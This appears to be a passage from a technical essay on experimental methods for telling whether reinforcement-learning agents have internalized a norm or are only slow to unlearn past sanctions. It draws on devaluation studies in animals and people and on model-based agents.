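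Baumann and colleagues' set-up would be easy to adapt. They fix the rewards for mutual cooperation and mutual defection at 3 and 1, and describe each game by its greed, the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and its fear, the gain from defecting against a defector. Raising both from 1 to 2 produces a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting always gains 2. Because those learners have fixed reward functions, the test should return a norm weight of zero, and any other result would mean the method is faulty.

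### Checking the estimate

Experimenters can use parameter recovery to find such faults before applying the method to real agents. They simulate learners with known norm weights, say 0, 0.5 and 0.9, estimate the weights from behavior alone, and compare the estimates with the true values.

In the toy model, lags at gains of 2 and 3 have a ratio of 1.5 when the norm weight w is zero. If chance makes the measured ratio 5 percent too high, the estimated norm weight is 0.26 berry points. If the ratio is 5 percent too low, the estimate is −0.35. With gains of 1 and 3, the same errors give estimates of only 0.07 and −0.08, so testing gains that are far apart makes the estimate less sensitive to error. An analysis that forbids negative norm weights would set the low estimates to zero but keep the high ones, so a group of agents with no norm weight would appear, on average, to have one.

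Model comparison tests whether a norm weight is needed to explain the data. One model fixes w at zero and fits only the learning rate, and the other fits both. The second model will always fit at least as well, so a fair comparison must account for its extra flexibility. One way is to hold back some of the data and check each model's predictions against it. Suppose the agents have w = 0.9, and the experimenter fits the simpler model to the lag of 9,800 at Δ = 2. The fitted model predicts a lag of 6,600 at Δ = 3, but the actual lag is 5,200. With enough runs, an error of that size is easy to detect.

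The model that wins the comparison predicts better than the other, but both may be wrong. For example, toy Q-learners with no norm weight need eleven unpunished bites at a gain of 1 and seven at a gain of 2, so their lags are about 440 and 280 choices. Applying the formula for the probability-adjusting agent to these lags gives a norm weight of −0.75, which would mean that the agents enjoyed breaking the norm. The experimenter can at least see from such a strange result that the formula may not suit these agents.

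Other mistakes produce plausible but wrong estimates. Mei and Osband's three-action escape times grew faster than 1/gap. If the lag were proportional to 1/Δ², doubling the gain would make decay four times as fast, and the two-action formula would give a norm weight of 0.67 for an agent that has none. More runs would make the estimate more precise but no closer to zero.

The experimenter therefore has to test the null on something other than the result it is meant to explain. It should reproduce how quickly the real agents learned to comply and predict how they recover from a penalty unrelated to any norm. For example, the environment could make green berries harmful for as long as the sanctions on red ones last, with the same loss per bite but no punishers, and then make them harmless again. If the real agents take longer than the null to return to green berries, the null is probably too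 fast, and their continued avoidance of red berries needs no special explanation. If the null correctly predicts the return to green berries but not to red ones, slow learning in general becomes a much less likely cause.

### When a milder threat works better

Varying the severity of the sanction offers another comparison, because a null learner usually complies for longer after a harsher sanction. Well-known research on children suggests that internalized compliance may instead last longer after a milder one.

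*Changing attitudes by changing behavior*, a textbook chapter, describes an experiment in which children rated some toys and an adult then forbade them to play with one, using either a harsh or a mild threat. None of the children played with the forbidden toy. When they rated the toys again, the children given the mild threat liked the forbidden toy less than they had before, and less than the children given the harsh threat did.

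*Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (Freedman, 1965) tested whether such an effect lasts. Children were left alone with a very desirable toy after a mild or severe threat against playing with it. Several weeks later, those who had not played with it got a second chance, with the threat removed. The study is known for finding that children who had resisted under the mild threat were more likely to leave the toy alone again. It is in effect a sanction-removal probe with two levels of threat severity.

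The usual explanation is that the child needs a reason for having left the toy alone. A severe threat is reason enough, but a mild one isn't, so a child who was mildly threatened justifies its behavior by deciding that it doesn't much want the toy.

The toy agents show how this could separate the hypotheses. Suppose two groups start at a violation rate of one half and train for 5,400 updates, one under a sanction of 2 and the other under 11. We can compare null learners with an invented learner that acquires a norm weight of 1.5 under the mild sanction and none under the severe one.

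| Learner | Updates until half of choices are violations, after a sanction of 2 | After a sanction of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Null learner | 5,400 | 54,000 |
| Invented learner | Never | 54,000 |

Slow unlearning predicts that the severe group will comply ten times as long as the mild group. If the mild group complies longer, this version of slow unlearning is wrong.

A severe penalty could disrupt a network's policy, as larger rewards did in Hao and colleagues' shared-critic runs. The severely punished group might then stop complying first even if no agent had internalized the norm. The experimenter should therefore simulate the matched learner that holds no norm at both severities, instead of assuming that compliance always lasts longer after harsher punishment.

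Selection could produce the same pattern. Freedman gave the second test only to children who had resisted at first. If the mild threat held back fewer children, those it did hold back may have been more obedient to begin with. An experimenter who probes only runs that reached stable compliance selects in a similar way, because a weak sanction may produce stable compliance only in runs that already had a low violation rate. Keeping every run in the analysis avoids this problem, as does applying the same selection to the null.

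The children's result may not carry over to artificial learners. A standard agent has no process that looks for reasons for its own behavior, and if its reward function is fixed, such a process would have nothing to change. The children also heard one threat and chose in one session, whereas agents learn from thousands of penalties. Designers could build a learner that infers its preferences from its own past choices and discounts those made under heavy threat. This learner might reproduce Freedman's pattern, but its designers would have built in the mechanism, so the result would not be evidence that sanctions create it in other learners.

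The children's lower ratings also raise the question of whether they had learned to value the rule or to like the toy less. Liking the toy less reduces Δ, the gain from violating, and valuing the rule raises w, but choices under the rule depend only on the difference between Δ and w. To separate the two explanations in the berry world, an experimenter could teach agents that the taboo applies on one map and has never applied on another, then offer them red berries on the second map. Agents that had learned to value the berry less would leave it there too, while agents that had only learned to value the norm would eat it.

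## Testing agents that can re-evaluate their choices at once

An experimenter can use a matched null learner to measure how long slow unlearning should last, or remove the delay by testing a model-based agent, which chooses actions by predicting their outcomes. If the experimenter corrects the agent's prediction of the sanction, the agent can change its behavior at the next bush without first eating a forbidden berry to learn that it is now the better choice.

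A planning version of the toy agent stores the berries' rewards of 4 and 5 and the sanction of 3 as separate numbers, which are again illustrative. Each time it chooses, it subtracts the sanction, and its norm weight w if it has one, from the reward for the forbidden berry. To inform the agent that the sanctions have ended, the experimenter sets the stored sanction to zero.

| Norm weight w | Value of the forbidden berry before (5 − 3 − w) | Value afterwards (5 − w) | Choice afterwards |
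|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | Forbidden berry |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | Forbidden berry |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | Permitted berry, worth 4 |

With w = 0, the agent eats the forbidden berry at its next choice. With w above 1, the gain from violating, it keeps complying even though its model correctly predicts no punishment. The learning rate and the length of training with punishment make no difference, because the agent has nothing to unlearn.

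A planner also makes w easy to measure. The experimenter raises the stored reward for the forbidden berry until the agent's choice changes. If w is 3, this happens once the reward exceeds 7. With a slow learner, each increase would take another long run.

The method works only if the model has a separate entry for the sanction. If the model has learned just the net reward of 2, the experimenter cannot set the sanction alone to zero. Overwriting the 2 with a 5 would also erase any norm weight that training had added to the same number.

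### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists developed this kind of test for animals. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unappealing by pairing them with illness, a step called outcome devaluation. Afterwards the rats can press the lever again but receive no pellets. A rat that presses to get pellets should now press less, while a rat that presses out of habit should continue. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports that rats press less for devalued food after moderate training but persist after extensive training.

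Withholding the pellets prevents the rats from learning during the test. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats whose pellets had made them ill pressed the lever as much as other rats while no pellets came. When pressing produced pellets again, they pressed less. A slow learner can therefore look like a planner if the test gives it feedback.

A related procedure, contingency degradation, changes the link between an action and its outcome. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, the first press in any second had a 1-in-20 chance of producing a pellet. The researchers then began delivering pellets with the same probability in seconds without a press, so pressing no longer affected the chance of getting one. According to *Bidirectional coordination of actions and habits by TrkB in mice*, researchers usually conclude that animals are goal-directed if they respond less after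 this change and acting out of habit if they respond as before.

Drummond and Niv (2024) trace both tests to a disagreement between Tolman's and Thorndike's theories. Tolman thought animals learn which outcome an action produces, so they should respond to a change in the outcome's value or in its link to the action. Thorndike thought they learn only to respond to a situation, so neither change should affect their behavior until they have retrained.

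In the berry world, setting the penalty for a hit to zero devalues the outcome, and punishing agents at random, whatever they eat, degrades the contingency. Animals need time to experience a degraded contingency and can learn during that time, so a decline in responding after degradation is weaker evidence of planning than an immediate response to devaluation.

Daw, Niv and Dayan gave these findings a computational explanation in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005). They proposed that the brain has both a model-based and a model-free system, and that the one with the less uncertain predictions controls behavior. The model-based system dominates early in training and the model-free system takes over with overtraining, according to the summary of their account in *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures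 for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies*. The model-free system then needs a lot of retraining before it reflects a change in reward. An artificial agent with both systems might likewise respond to the end of sanctions if tested early in training, but ignore it if tested later.

But an agent can pass a devaluation test without planning. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* discusses learners that store which situations usually follow from a choice and combine this record with current rewards. A berry agent of this type would respond at once if hits stopped carrying a penalty. If the punishers stopped firing instead, its record would still predict hits, and the agent would keep complying until it had relearned what follows a bite.

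An agent can also fail the test without having outdated values. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes recent doubts about equating habits with model-free learning, and recent accounts that link habits to repetition instead. An agent whose program favors frequently repeated actions could keep complying with the norm even if its predictions were correct and it had no norm weight.

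### People who know that the shock has gone

De Wit and colleagues ran devaluation tests on people, using punishments in some of them. In one experiment, 74 students wore electrodes on both wrists. A signal on the left or right of a screen warned of an unpleasant shock to that wrist, which they could prevent by pressing a pedal on the same side in time. One group had two training trials with each signal and another had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participants it would receive no more shocks. Neither wrist was shocked during the test, so the participants could not learn anything new from it.

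Pressing fell by 74 percent for the disconnected wrist and by 2 percent for the other wrist. Longer training did not significantly change this difference. A second experiment used an unpleasant noise and gave one group 96 trials per signal. Responding to the harmless signal fell by 79 percent.

The wrist that stayed connected shows that the participants had not just lost interest. A berry experiment could copy this control by making both red and blue berries taboo, then ending the sanctions for red ones only and telling the agents. A planner with no norm weight should return to the red berries and keep avoiding the blue ones.

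The participants also rated their confidence that the signal no longer meant a shock at about 85 out of 100 on average, so some of the remaining presses may have come from doubt. Thirty-three trials is also very little training compared with what most artificial agents receive, and de Wit and colleagues accept that more training might have made people less flexible.

*Mapping affective pathways to compulsion* describes studies in which people with obsessive-compulsive disorder were more likely to keep avoiding a shock after long training, even though the experimenters had openly switched it off. De Wit and colleagues' results suggest that weak goal-directed control explains this better than unusually strong habits do. Under either explanation, a person can keep responding after the change is announced without valuing the response.

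### Tests on deep reinforcement-learning agents

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar test of deep model-based agents, though without norms or sanctions. The agents trained in a world with two goals. Goal A gave a reward of 4 and goal B gave 2, so the best policy was to head for A from almost everywhere. The researchers then cut A's reward to 1 and trained the agents only in a zone around A that they could not leave until the episode ended. The agents got plenty of evidence about A's new reward but no new experience of the rest of the world. A good planner should now head for B from anywhere outside the zone.

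Researchers ran a version of this test in which PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn a model of their world from images, moved a jointed arm to a target. Neither adapted effectively. When old experience stayed in the replay buffer, their models continued to overestimate A's reward. Clearing the buffer when the reward changed let the models learn A's new reward, but they forgot the rewards elsewhere. An earlier study found that MuZero, another model-based agent, also adapted poorly.

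These agents have no equivalent of a norm weight, yet they failed to re-evaluate their choices. An experimenter who assumed that any model-based agent would switch at once could mistake such a failure for internalization. As with the null learner, the experimenter should therefore first check that the agent responds to a change in the reward for green berries.

Wan and colleagues also compared three simple model-based agents in a small grid world. All three learned the original task about equally well, but only one adapted. It predicted one step ahead and kept recalculating the values of randomly chosen places across the grid. An agent that recalculated only the value of its current location failed. An agent that learned to predict two steps ahead also failed, because its predictions assumed that it would keep behaving as before. Both of these agents mostly moved back and forth and earned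 nothing. A berry agent that failed in this way would have a violation count of zero.

Later work has looked for ways to keep world models up to date. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes discarding only old experience that is close to new observations. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) tests other modifications of PlaNet and Dreamer on the same arm task.

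*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a devaluation test for agents built on language models but does not run it. Two identical copies of an agent would learn by reward how to respond to each cue, one training briefly and the other at length. The experimenter would then make an outcome worthless, with or without telling the agents, and test them without feedback.

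Their subject is compulsive behavior, but some of their controls would also suit experiments on norms. They would check whether the agent has learned which outcome each response brings, since otherwise it could not act on the announcement. They also recommend a "told copy", which is the same model without the training but with the training history in its prompt. If a told copy that has only read about punishment also avoids red berries after the announcement, the experimenter cannot attribute the trained agent's persistence to the sanctions, because the model may be continuing a familiar kind of story. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that induced or measured psychological states in machines and found that none had run a told copy.

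### Why a planner may still comply

Planning helps much less if the experimenter switches off the punishment without telling the planner, because the planner's model still predicts a sanction. Suppose the planning toy agent estimates the probability of a sanction, starting from 1, with a learning rate of 0.1. After n unpunished bites its estimate is 0.9ⁿ. It prefers the forbidden berry once the expected sanction, 3 × 0.9ⁿ, drops below 1, which takes eleven bites, as many as the Q-learner needs. If the agent instead uses the share of all its past bites that drew a sanction, and it has 100 punished bites on record, it needs 201 unpunished bites before it prefers the forbidden berry.

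Unlike the toy Q-learner, which learns only from its own rewards, a planner can also learn by watching other agents. If it sees a scripted violator eat red berries without being punished, it can update its model without eating any itself, provided it assumes that the punishers treat all agents alike.

Even a planner with a correct model may keep complying. Many planners look only a few steps ahead and add a stored estimate of the value of everything after that. Suppose the sanction used to arrive three steps after the agent ate a berry. An agent that looks one step ahead adds the berry's reward of 5 to a stored value of −3 and refuses the berry. Setting the sanction to zero in its model makes no difference, because its calculation stops before the sanction would have come. An agent that looked four steps ahead would eat the berry. Wan and colleagues believe that stored values partly explain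 MuZero's poor adaptation.

Whether an agent can re-evaluate its choices at once also depends on how it uses its model. As *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* explains, PlaNet uses its model to search for the best action each time it acts, while DreamerV2 trains a policy and a value estimate on its model's predictions. Correcting DreamerV2's model would therefore not change its choices until the experimenter retrained the policy and value estimate on the corrected model's predictions.

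Results from a planner may also not apply to the agents under study. Suppose policy-gradient agents keep avoiding red berries, while a planner trained under the same sanctions eats them as soon as it learns that the punishment has ended. This shows that an informed agent gains by violating the norm, which makes lingering enforcement an unlikely explanation. But it leaves open whether the policy-gradient agents are slow to unlearn the norm or have acquired values that the planner did not.

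If the original agent has a learned internal reward, like Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's, the experimenter can copy that reward into a planner that has an accurate model of the world without sanctions. If the planner complies, the learned reward is enough to sustain the norm without habit. However, the planner may find situations where the learned reward is badly wrong and behave in ways the original agent never would.

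### Making the agent violate the norm

Forced exposure can give a model-free agent the missing evidence. The experimenter overrides the agent's choices so that it eats a set number of unpunished red berries while it keeps learning, then lets it choose for itself.

The toy Q-learner needs at least eleven forced bites, and 30 bring its estimate of the berry's reward to about 4.87, close to the true 5. If an agent with such an accurate estimate still refuses the berry, an outdated reward prediction cannot be the cause. The agent may have a norm weight, breaking the norm may not benefit it once later consequences are counted, or its policy may not yet reflect its estimates.

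The number of exposures an agent needs depends on its training. *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* reports a similar procedure with rats that had learned to avoid a shock signaled by a tone. Rats trained for 8 days and rats trained for 20 days avoided the shock about equally well. The researchers then played the tone without shocks and prevented the rats from making the avoidance response. When the rats could avoid again, 37 percent of the 8-day group still did so, compared with 75 percent of the 20-day group. A longer period of exposure prevented this effect of extra training. An experimenter who used only the shorter period might have concluded that the extra training had produced a permanent change.

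Where the exposure happens also matters. Wan and colleagues' agents trained at length in the zone where the reward had changed, which was in effect forced exposure, but they did not adapt elsewhere. If the experimenter always places a berry agent right next to a red bush, the agent may learn that eating from the bush is rewarding but not that walking to it is worthwhile. Forced trials should therefore include the walk and be run both with and without other agents nearby.

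Forcing can also train an agent to violate the norm, regardless of what it learns about the sanctions. The simplest policy-gradient rule makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. In ordinary training, rewards for the permitted action make violations less likely, but forced trials don't provide those rewards.

If the toy agent that adjusts its probabilities starts with a violation rate of 1 percent and uses a step size of 0.01, about 110 unpunished forced bites raise that rate to one half under the simplest rule. If the sanctions are still in force and each bite yields only 2, it takes about 280 forced bites to reach the same rate. The agent then eats the forbidden berry in half its choices, even though each violation earns it 2 less than complying would.

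The experimenter can detect this problem by forcing a second group to eat the same number of berries with the sanctions still on. If that group also violates more often afterwards, the forcing itself has changed the behavior. Some learning rules avoid the problem. If the toy agent subtracts its current average reward from each reward, it needs about 710 unpunished bites to reach one half, and punished bites lower its violation rate. The Q-learner's estimate depends only on what the berry yields, not on who chose the bite.

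Forced violations might also reduce the norm weight of an agent that can acquire one. The experimenter can reduce this risk by freezing any learned internal reward during the forced trials and letting only the policy and value estimates change. Otherwise, an agent that violates the norm after forced exposure may have been slow to unlearn it, or may have lost a norm weight during the procedure.

### Norms that last among fast learners

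Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan show in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* that agents can learn norms quickly and still sustain them for a long time. Their planning agents collect apples near a river that needs cleaning, and no agent punishes another. Each agent considers 68 possible rules, such as a ban on taking apples from another agent's territory, and starts by giving each rule a 5 percent probability. It assumes that the others follow shared rules, so it raises a rule's probability when their behavior fits that rule better than it fits self-interest.

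In the first experiment, a newcomer joined three agents that already followed five rules. The newcomer obeyed any rule whose probability reached 95 percent. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas model-free agents can need millions of steps to learn norms. But it also overgeneralized, and by the end only about a third of the rules it had accepted were among the five.

The agents obey the rules they accept because their designers built a penalty into their planning. Breaking an accepted prohibition subtracts 1, as much as eating an apple adds. The agents therefore have a norm weight of 1 from the start, although it affects their choices only once they believe in a rule. The newcomer learned the content of the rules but already had the motive to obey them, although the paper describes its norms as "internalized".

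In another experiment, six agents had limited life spans, and newcomers with little belief in any norm replaced those that died. A prohibition on overharvesting apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations such as cleaning the river died out even when agents lived for 600. Each obligation applied to a single role held by two agents, so newcomers had few chances to see anyone fulfill it. The agents also drew a new sample of rules to follow every ten steps, and often abandoned an obligation halfway through.

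Slow unlearning cannot explain why the prohibition lasted, because the newcomers had nothing to unlearn. Agents that believed in the prohibition obeyed it, their obedience convinced newcomers that it existed, and the built-in penalty for violations gave the newcomers a reason to obey it too. Fast learning helped the prohibition survive, because each newcomer learned it before the older agents died.

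These agents store their beliefs about norms separately from their motive to obey them, so an experimenter can change either one alone. The table gives predictions, not published results, for planners that believe in a norm.

| Why the planner complies | After learning that nobody punishes violations | After learning that the norm no longer exists |
|---|---|---|
| It expects sanctions and has no violation cost | Violates | Violates, if it infers that punishment has ended too |
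| Its violation cost exceeds the gain from violating | Complies | Violates |

An agent in the bottom row keeps its motive even when it stops complying. Because the motive is separate from the agent's beliefs and planning method, setting the violation cost to zero in a copy of the agent removes only the motive, so the copy also serves as a very close null.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also suggest that agents might learn the content of norms through a model but acquire the motive to obey through model-free learning. Telling such an agent that the sanctions have ended would correct its beliefs but not its motive, so it would keep complying, like an agent with a norm weight. Forced exposure could separate the two cases, because unpunished violations would gradually weaken a motive that only reflects past sanctions but would not change a fixed norm weight.
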